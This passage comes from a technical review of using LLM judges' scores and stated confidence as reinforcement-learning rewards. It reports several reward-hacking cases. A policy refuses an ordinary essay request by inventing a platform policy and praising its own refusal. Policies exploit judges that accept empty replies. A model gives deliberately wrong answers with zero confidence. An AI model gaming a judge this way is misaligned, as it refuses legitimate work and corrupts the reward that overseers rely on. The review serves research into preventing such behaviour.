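The last row gives a reason not to judge a reward by discrimination alone. The trained reward model's score brought no benefit when the researchers added it to the test result without multiplying by uplift. A planner could then be rewarded for reasoning that looked sound but didn't help the second model.

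Multiplying by uplift stops a shared error in the score from cancelling, because *u* differs between answers. Raising every *s* by 0.1, for example, adds 0.05*u* to each reward. The tests don't always prevent amplification either. If all eight pieces of reasoning pass and have the same positive uplift, a single stray score of 0.8 among seven of 1.0 still gets the full −2.65.

### Other runs with a judge's score

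Agnihotri and Kapoor's run is still the closest to training on stated confidence. Other runs used ratings or checklists.

*EQPO* (2025), a study of clinical reasoning, added Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rating of the reasoning, from 1 to 5, to a reward for correct answers. The study compared two training methods in a run of only 50 steps. Both methods used the rating, so the study shows that the rating can be included in the reward, but not whether including it helps.

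Fu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 questions, using their checklist score as the reward. Checklists written from five points of view, such as a user's and an expert's, beat the best single-view checklist by 1.7 points on one test of open-ended answers and 3.4 on another. All the rewards in that comparison were built from yes-or-no items, so the gains are better evidence for the effect of what the judge checks than of how finely it scores.

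None of these runs isolates coarseness or sensitivity to wording, and none uses a judge's written probability as the reward. The pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* comes closest to isolating coarseness, with a single run on a yes-or-no verdict.

To isolate the effect of coarseness, a researcher could take one judge with a fine-grained score, round that score to twenty, five or two levels, and train a policy on each version. To test the effect of wording, the researcher could compare using one prompt for each group of answers with using a random prompt for each answer. Using one prompt per group should be nearly harmless because the prompt's effect cancels within the group, while random prompts should add noise.

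### Policies that raise the score without better answers

The most serious answer-specific errors are those the policy can learn to cause. The reward then goes up without any improvement in the quality it is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used quality ratings from 0 to 9 as a training reward. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the ratings of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used the smaller judges to reward three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The judges rated the policies' answers, not their own.

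When the judge rated answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9. Their ratings from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, even at 14 billion parameters. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set poorly predicted what happened in training. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, multiplied by 100.

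| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Did policies end with high reference ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with checklists | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | No |

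The two successes were deceptive. After 1,100 training steps, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused an ordinary request for an essay. Its response cited a platform policy forbidding the essay, and included invented text for that policy and an assessment praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. The reference judge still rated such outputs highly after its prompt was rewritten several times to counter them. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, the model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

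Coarse numbers can't explain this, because the researchers used a finer signal, the average of the possible scores weighted by the judge's token probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation may have contributed, though. Even when every answer in a group scores close to 9, differences of a few hundredths still produce full-sized advantages, so a policy can keep refining its trick after the reward has almost stopped rising. The study didn't test this separately.

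Some of these tricks might work less well on a judge that states a probability of correctness, since a refusal contains no answer to check. But a response that asserts its own correctness could raise that probability as easily as it raises a quality rating, and an open-ended proof may have no final answer to check against a reference.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows how the advantage formula affects the start of such behaviour. Its judges compared a small policy's mathematics answers with the correct ones and returned a yes or a no. Some judges also accepted certain empty replies that contained no mathematics. The researchers first taught the policy to produce such replies occasionally, then trained it with the judge's verdict as the only reward. For each kind of reply, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all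 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product.

Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. In the first ten steps, the judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to these questions, so an accepted trick was often one of very few rewarded answers in its group and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy questions, where the judges accepted about two thirds of the answers, the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy questions came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause, but the formula for two-valued groups predicts a difference in this direction.

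Policies that had not been taught to give empty replies never exploited the judge within 300 steps. This is only partly reassuring, because the refusal strategy in Liu and colleagues' runs seems to have emerged after 700 to 1,000 steps without being taught. If the reward were a stated confidence, the same arithmetic would apply to a hard question on which the judge gives most attempts 60 and one persuasive wrong answer 90. The wrong answer would get the largest advantage in its group, and models are usually most overconfident on hard questions.

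## What recovers a finer or steadier signal?

A finer score breaks ties, and GRPO gives each broken tie full weight. Breaking ties helps training only if the new order is right more often than chance. Adding a random decimal to every score would also remove the ties, but the policy would learn from noise. A method that produces more distinct values therefore needs evidence that those values are informative.

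The main methods have different costs and address different faults.

| Method | Extra cost | Fault it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probabilities behind the written number | Almost none, but needs access to token probabilities | Ties |
| Average repeated replies | One judge reply per repeat | Ties and random variation |
| Compare answers instead of rating them | Many judge replies | Crowding on a few values |
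| Discount confidence when rival answers also get high numbers | One rating per rival | Overconfidence shared by all answers to a question |
| Train the model to state better numbers | Labelled answers and a training run | Poor calibration, and ties if the reward targets them |

Changing the scale would take fewer resources than any of these, but the evidence for the 0–20 scale is unreliable. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 to 9. On that scale, the area under Qwen3-32B's accuracy-rejection curve was 0.716, almost the same as the 0.713 on the 0–100 scale.

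### The probabilities behind the digits

When a judge writes 95, it may have come close to writing 90 or 85. The written number doesn't show this, but the token probabilities do. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each digit with its average, weighted by those probabilities:

confidence = Σ 10*d* · *P*(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* · *P*(units digit = *d*)

Both sums run over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose the judge gives the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8. After writing the 9, it gives the second digit a 70% chance of being 5, a 20% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 8. The tens contribute 88 and the units 4.3, so the score is 92.3 instead of 95.

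The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they aren't. The probabilities for the second digit apply only after a 9, and the judge might have continued differently after an 8. An exact calculation would need another run of the model for each possible first digit. In this example the error is less than one point, whatever the judge would have written after an 8. An error that small is harmless for a threshold, but it could reverse the order of two nearly equal answers in a training group.

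The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token. The formula has no term for a third digit, so it would need changing for a judge that often writes 100. Some services don't return token probabilities.

The method gave 630 distinct values on SST-2, and on the product-matching task it raised the number from 11 to 2,227. The table compares this method with three others, using results for Qwen3-32B averaged over the four datasets. Cost is relative to asking for a label alone, and the models were rating their own labels.

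| Method | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy-rejection area (steps) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |

Digit probabilities matched the mean of four confidences on the accuracy-rejection measure with a quarter of the compute. But the 0.023 rise in the area under the curve overstates what the digits add. Drawing the curve in steps lowers the score of a method with ties, so any method that breaks them tends to score higher, even if it breaks them at random. AUROC counts each tie as half, which is what random tie-breaking would earn on average, and it rose by only 0.009. If a quarter of the pairs of right and wrong labels were tied, that gain would mean the digit probabilities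 ordered about 54% of the tied pairs correctly.

The film-review example has the same problem. With digit probabilities, a company that needs 98% accuracy has to reject 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%, but rejecting tied labels at random would bring that down to about 26%. The difference between 26% and 28.1% depends on one or two mistakes, so it is too small to show that digit probabilities do worse than random rejection, and there is no evidence here that they do better.

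The new scores also mostly agree with the old ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, ranging from 0.76 on product matching to 0.97 on five-grade film reviews. For these tasks, digit probabilities make it easier to set a threshold but aren't much better at separating the model's mistakes from its correct answers.

### Averaging over a judge's possible scores

The same idea works much better for judges that compare responses to the same prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges rated other models' responses for quality, not for the probability of being correct. Each test item paired a preferred response with a rejected one, and a judge earned one point for ranking the preferred response higher and half a point for a tie.

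The researchers compared the judge's most likely score, the one it would normally write, with the mean of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test category. The table gives results for judges that rated one response at a time from 1 to 9 without first explaining their reasoning. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and MT-Bench has two-turn conversations rated by people.

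| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy, most likely score | Accuracy, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the gain from using the mean score instead of the most likely one comes from ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean put 72% of those pairs in the right order. Since a tie already counts as half correct, breaking ties with the mean adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 percentage points, compared with an actual gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. When the most likely scores weren't tied, they were about as accurate as the means.

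These judges could therefore often tell which response was better even when they would have written the same number for both. This supports the idea that models' habits in writing numbers hide a finer estimate. The result for Qwen3-32B's digits was weak by contrast, but the tasks differ in several ways. RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, many of them clearly different in quality, while the classification study compares labels for different texts. A policy's answers to one question may be harder to tell apart than RewardBench's pairs, so 72% is probably optimistic for training.

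Wang and colleagues also tried a scale from 1 to 99. The table shows how often scores tied on RewardBench, and how often the mean correctly ordered pairs that tied on the most likely score. For the last column, they rounded each mean to the nearest whole number.

| Judge | Levels | Ties, most likely score | Mean correct on those ties | Ties, rounded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 17% | 72% | 16% |
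| GPT-4o | 99 | 20% | 73% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 35% | 69% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 24% | 70% | 7% |

With 99 levels instead of nine, GPT-4o's written scores tied slightly more often, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama's tied less often, but its accuracy didn't improve on RewardBench. The finer scale did little for the written scores, probably because the judges kept using a few of the levels. The scale mattered more after averaging, since a mean rounded to one of 99 levels keeps most of its detail. An unrounded mean doesn't need the finer scale, and GPT-4o's was less accurate with 99 levels than with nine, at 86.7%.

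A further adjustment lowers a response's mean score when some of its possible scores are much lower. It improved results by less than a point in most tests.

#### Reasoning narrows the distribution

The benefit shrinks when the judge reasons first. If a judge writes a short explanation that ends by calling an answer wrong, the score that follows is almost settled, so the probabilities of the possible scores show little of the doubt the judge might have had before starting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores on RewardBench averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

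For the four judges rating one response at a time, removing the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points on average, and that of the most likely score by 1.4. Most of this gain came from the smaller models, and GPT-4o's mean improved by only 0.6 points. The experiment used a single prompt that asked for a brief explanation, so it gives little evidence about current models that reason at length. A judge that needs to check a proof step by step would lose far more accuracy by answering immediately than it would gain from a wider distribution.

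#### Merging both orders

Probabilities also help when a judge compares two answers in one prompt and favours one position. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order reversed. Suppose the judge gives the answer 24 a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Each answer wins once, so counting verdicts produces a tie, but averaging the probabilities gives 24 a 65% chance and the win. Averaging cancels the 25 points by which the judge favoured the first position.

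Merging the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner, instead of merging the two verdicts, made Llama 3.1 8B much more accurate when it explained its choice and could declare a tie. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. The method needs nothing beyond the second request. However, squared error on RewardBench rose from 0.240 to 0.265, because the method declares an outright winner even when the two orders disagree. Keeping the averaged probability as the score avoids this and reduces the error to 0.222, with the same accuracy.

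None of these tests used the scores to train a policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies on a probability-weighted mean of quality scores, and the policies still learned to exploit the judges. A mean reflects a judge's uncertainty more accurately than a single score does, but it also includes the judge's consistent errors.

### Averaging repeated replies

A developer without access to token probabilities can ask the judge several times, with some randomness, and average the replies. Averaging has a further advantage if the judge reasons before answering, because each reply can follow a different line of reasoning, whereas the token probabilities after one analysis reflect only that analysis.

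*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to reason before judging. One version rates a single response from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. The researchers tested it on PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences between chatbot responses with pairs of right and wrong answers to verifiable questions.

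| Judge and method | All of PPE | Human preferences | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, one reply without randomness | 54.5% | 54.9% | 53.8% |
| 8B, one random reply | 55.8% | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| 8B, mean of 32 replies | 60.4% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| 70B, one reply without randomness | 57.8% | 50.6% | 65.0% |
| 70B, mean of 32 replies | 70.0% | 65.1% | 74.8% |

These gains look large partly because the accuracy figures almost certainly count every tie as an error. On the right and wrong answers, the untrained Llama 8B scored 42.9% accuracy and tied on 25.1% of pairs. If ties had already earned half a point, its accuracy would have been below the 50% expected from guessing.

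The trained 8B judge tied 9.4% of these pairs when it gave one reply. Counting each tie as half a point, the expected result of breaking it at random, would raise its accuracy from 53.8% to 58.5%. The mean of 32 replies reached 60.7%, so only about 2 points of the 7-point gain came from better ranking. For the 70B judge, the same correction reduces a gain of nearly 10 points to about 3. The real gains may be slightly larger, because the means may still include a few ties.

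Repeated rating uses a lot of compute for gains of this size. Rating each of eight answers 32 times takes 256 replies per question, and the judge typically wrote 300 to 400 tokens of reasoning in each reply.

#### What averaging cannot remove

Each reply's score is the judge's long-run average for that answer plus a random error. Averaging *n* independent replies leaves the expected value unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so with 32 replies it is less than a fifth as large. If the judge consistently overrates an answer, the average overrates it just as much.

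Averaging can even make such a mistake more consistent. Suppose single scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's long-run averages for a right and a wrong answer differ by 5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the right answer has these chances of getting the higher mean:

| Replies averaged | Judge favours the right answer by 5 | Judge favours the wrong answer by 5 |
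|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% |
| 32 | 98% | 2% |

If the judge shares the policy's misconception, averaging removes the random errors that would sometimes have favoured the right answer, so a policy trained on the averages would learn the mistake faster.

Repeating one prompt doesn't remove the effect of its wording either. In the earlier example of a judge asked with two wordings, the variance was 16.7 within a wording and 25 between wordings. If those values held for many wordings, 32 replies to one prompt would leave a variance of about 25.5, while 32 replies spread evenly over eight wordings would leave about 3.6. A developer who averages replies should therefore usually vary the wording too. All the answers in a group should get the same set of wordings, so that any shift common to the answers still cancels.

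A developer could spend the same budget on more training groups instead of averaging replies, which is simpler because random errors in the judge's scores already average out over many groups. Averaging thirty-two replies makes the most sense when the policy's answers are expensive to generate, or when the score is used once, to pick the final answer.

### Comparing instead of rating

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a number. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) applies this idea to confidence. In earlier work that motivated the study, GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the examples in 12 datasets.

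Their method first has a model answer every question in a set. It then shows the model two of the questions with its answers and asks which one it is more confident of having answered correctly. The method compares each question with only some of the others, chosen at random, and the results may be inconsistent, as in a chess tournament.

A ranking method turns these choices into scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, each question *i* has a positive score *s*ᵢ, and the chance that the model prefers it to question *j* is

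*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

A question with a score of 3 should therefore win 75% of its comparisons with a question that has a score of 1. A program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, with a small penalty for extreme scores. The researchers also tried Elo ratings, which start equal and change after every comparison, and TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. All three methods gave similar results.

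Five models answered multiple-choice questions from 14 datasets and rated their own answers. The researchers measured each model's average accuracy as it declined more and more of its least confident answers. They broke ties with a little random noise so that the comparisons had no unfair advantage over coarse numbers. The table gives the gain in percentage points for each model's best ranking method. The repeated numbers come from 15 requests per question, as do the comparisons.

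| Model | Gain over one stated number | Gain over repeated stated numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 |

About half of the average gain over a single number comes from asking many times, and the other half comes from comparing. The models tested are now old, and the method helped least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already stated comparatively useful numbers.

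For a reward, the larger problem is that the method compares answers to different questions. GPT-4o scored 81.9% when it saw only the two questions and had to say which was harder, compared with 84.0% when stating confidence numbers directly and 87.2% when comparing with its answers visible. Seeing the answers clearly helped, but question difficulty alone came close to matching the stated numbers. A ranking across questions could be useful for filtering a dataset, but the method can't rank several answers to one question unless the developer changes it to compare those answers with each other.

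The scores also depend on which questions are in the set. The researchers rescale them to run from 0 for the lowest in the set to 1 for the highest, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. Adding a very easy question could lower the other scores.

#### Rival answers to one question

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 judges to compare two answers to the same question as well as to rate answers singly. The table gives their accuracy on PPE's pairs of right and wrong answers. The first row uses the correction for ties described above.

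| Method | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per answer, ties counting half | 58.5% | 71.9% |
| One comparison | 59.2% | 72.9% |
| Mean of 32 ratings per answer | 60.7% | 74.8% |
| Majority of 32 comparisons | 61.9% | 73.7% |

Comparing two answers was hardly better than rating each one once ties were counted fairly, and the 70B judge did best with averaged ratings. Reversing the order of the two answers changed the 8B judge's verdict in 36.8% of pairs and the 70B judge's in 21.9%. Adding a reward for giving the right verdict in both orders reduced the 8B judge's rate of changed verdicts to 28.7%.

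Comparing eight answers in pairs takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is shown in both orders, while rating them individually takes eight ratings. Asking the model to rank the whole group in one prompt takes less computation than comparing every pair. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the six responses to each MT-Bench prompt this way. It put 86.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 83.2% for the mean of its single ratings, but the order of the responses affected it more than when it compared them in pairs first.

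A forced ranking gives every group a training signal, including groups whose answers are all equally good. If a developer uses the ranks as rewards, GRPO will push the policy towards whichever correct answer happened to be ranked first. Allowing ties, or using the probability of each choice instead of the verdict alone, would reduce this problem.

### Discounting confidence in rival answers

In the classification study, asking for two guesses with a confidence for each raised AUROC more than digit probabilities or averaging did, possibly because the model could compare its first choice with a rival answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) introduces DiNCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), a method that uses rival answers systematically. It is designed to correct for suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept a claim because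 it appears in the prompt.

Suppose a model has no information about an actor. It gives a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% probability that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two probabilities should total at most 100%, but they total 120%. The excess suggests that the model would rate almost any plausible year as likely.

*DiNCo* has the model generate several rival answers and rate each one in a separate prompt. It then divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

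normalised confidence = *f*(*c*₀) / max(1, *f*(*c*₀) + Σ *w*(*c*) *f*(*c*))

Here *f* is the model's confidence in an answer, *c*₀ is the main answer, and the sum runs over the rivals *c*. The weight *w* is small if a rival repeats another one or doesn't contradict the main answer, so "24" and "twenty-four" don't count as rivals. These weights come from a small language model trained to recognise when one statement implies or contradicts another. The minimum of 1 prevents the method from raising a low confidence when no rival seems plausible.

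In the divisor example, the judge rated the answer 24 at 95%, the answer 20 at 90% and the answer 12 at 65%. These add up to 250%, so the normalised values are 38%, 36% and 26%. If the judge had given the other two answers only 5% between them, the total would be 100% and normalising would leave the answer 24 at 95%.

Rating the rivals in separate prompts is essential because a model that sees them together can easily make its numbers add up to 100, which hides the inconsistency.

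Wang and Stengel-Eskin looked for suggestibility in Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. A model that recognised its ignorance would give little confidence to any of the answers on questions it got wrong, so its total confidence across them would be lower than on questions it got right. The total was close to zero for many of the questions the model got wrong, but both the mean and the median were higher than for the questions it got right. This supports suggestibility as an explanation, although a wrong answer is only a rough sign that the model lacked knowledge.

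The full method averages the normalised confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. The two can differ considerably. Among ten candidate answers to each question, the answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest in only 592 of 1,000 cases.

Each method in the table except the single token probability had a budget of ten samples, guesses or rival answers. The model wrote all its guesses and its confidence in each in a single reply, while the other methods with this budget needed several requests. SimpleQA is a harder set of factual questions. The models rated their own answers.

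| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "Yes" | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Written numbers for several guesses | 0.341 | 0.604 | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Normalised token probability | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| *DiNCo* | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
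| *DiNCo* with written numbers | not tested | not tested | 0.161 | 0.605 |

The main version of *DiNCo* improves both calibration and discrimination, but it relies on token probabilities. The version that uses numbers written by GPT-4.1 had a lower calibration error than the other written numbers but a slightly lower AUROC. Agreement between samples separated right from wrong answers much better than this version did. The written version therefore corrects the overall level of the numbers without recovering much information about which answers are right.

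*DiNCo* also reduced saturation. For Qwen3-8B, it gave different confidences to the two questions in 99.8% of pairs, compared with 67.0% for the token probability alone and 83.2% for agreement between as many as 100 samples. Random numbers would also score close to 100% on this measure, so the gain matters only because AUROC rose too.

#### Why normalising does little within a group

The method assumes that suggestibility inflates confidence in all the answers to a question by about the same factor. If so, that factor cancels in group-relative training. For example, dividing 95, 90 and 65 by 2.5 keeps their order and relative spacing, so GRPO's advantages don't change. The correction does matter when comparing confidence with a threshold or across questions.

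Normalising could be useful in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation. There, it would shrink the gaps between scores on questions where the judge rates every answer as plausible, giving those questions less weight in training. The policy's other answers could serve as the rivals, so a developer wouldn't have to generate them separately. No one seems to have published an experiment on this.

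The agreement half of *DiNCo* does change the differences within a group, because answers that appear more often get a higher score. That helps if the policy's most common answer is usually right. On questions where the policy keeps making the same mistake, this score would reward the mistake and make it more common.

### Training for better numbers

All the methods so far leave the model unchanged. A developer who has some questions with known answers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. The reward has to be a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score when the stated confidence matches the model's actual confidence.

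A natural penalty, the absolute gap between stated confidence and outcome, fails this test. A model with a 60% chance of being right would incur an average penalty of 0.48 by stating 60%, but only 0.40 by stating 100%. Training with this penalty would push the model towards stating only 0% or 100%, making its confidence numbers even coarser.

Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, solves the problem. If *p* is the chance of being right and *c* is the stated confidence, the average penalty is

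*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

which is lowest when *c* = *p*. The reward is this penalty with its sign reversed.

A Brier-score reward can create a perverse incentive when the model also writes the answer, because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. The usual protection is to add a reward for correct answers, which must be large enough relative to the Brier penalty. The table gives the average reward on a question where an honest attempt has a 50% chance of success.

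| Reward | Honest attempt, stating 50 | Deliberately wrong, stating 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, minus three times the penalty | −0.25 | 0 |

Only the second reward favours an honest attempt. More generally, a model that attempts an answer and honestly states its chance *p* of being right receives *p*² on average, so a answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. Tan and colleagues prove which combinations have this property. In experiments with mathematics problems and questions about supplied documents, they found that models exploited some of the rewards that lack it, while the rewards that have it resisted hacking.

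The Brier penalty alone would be safe for a judge that rates another model's answers, because the judge can't make those answers wrong. However, these experiments trained models to rate their own answers, and a judge would need training on answers from the policy it will score.

#### Calibration improves more easily than coarseness

Proper rewards can differ in how they penalize errors. The Brier penalty is the same for a confidence 10 points too high as for one 10 points too low. Tan and colleagues also constructed rewards that punish one direction less than the other, and the trained models tended to err in the direction punished less, as expected. This finding concerns calibration and doesn't show that the models' numbers became finer. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that they would.

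With the Brier penalty, stating *c* instead of the true chance *p* costs an average of (*c* − *p*)². For a model with a 62.5% chance of being right, the costs are:

| Stated confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 62.5 | 0 |
| 60 or 65 | 0.0006 |
| 70 | 0.0056 |
| 90 | 0.0756 |

Moving from 90 to 65 removes more than 99% of the loss. Moving from 65 to 62.5 gains only 0.0006, which would be hard to notice among rewards that vary by up to 1 depending on whether the answer is right. This kind of training should therefore stop a model from writing 90 for everything, if it can tell its good answers from its bad ones, but it gives the model almost no incentive to stop using multiples of five. Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best choice for a model restricted to a fixed list of values is one of the two permitted values on either side of the true chance. A coarse set of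 numbers can thus be fully consistent with a proper reward.

Rewarding a judge for scoring two responses in the right order targets ties more directly. The rating version of J1 was trained on pairs in which one response was known to be better. It scored each response separately and earned a point only when the better one got the higher score, so ties earned nothing. On PPE's right and wrong answers, ties fell from 25.1% for the original Llama 8B to 9.4% after training. With ties counted as half correct, accuracy rose from about 55.5% to 58.5%.

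Training thus removed well over half of the ties but improved ranking only modestly. The scores aren't probabilities, because the reward depends only on which of the two scores is higher. A judge could get the maximum reward by giving 3.1 to every right answer and 3.0 to every wrong one. As with judge B, a developer would need to correct its scores separately before using them with a threshold.
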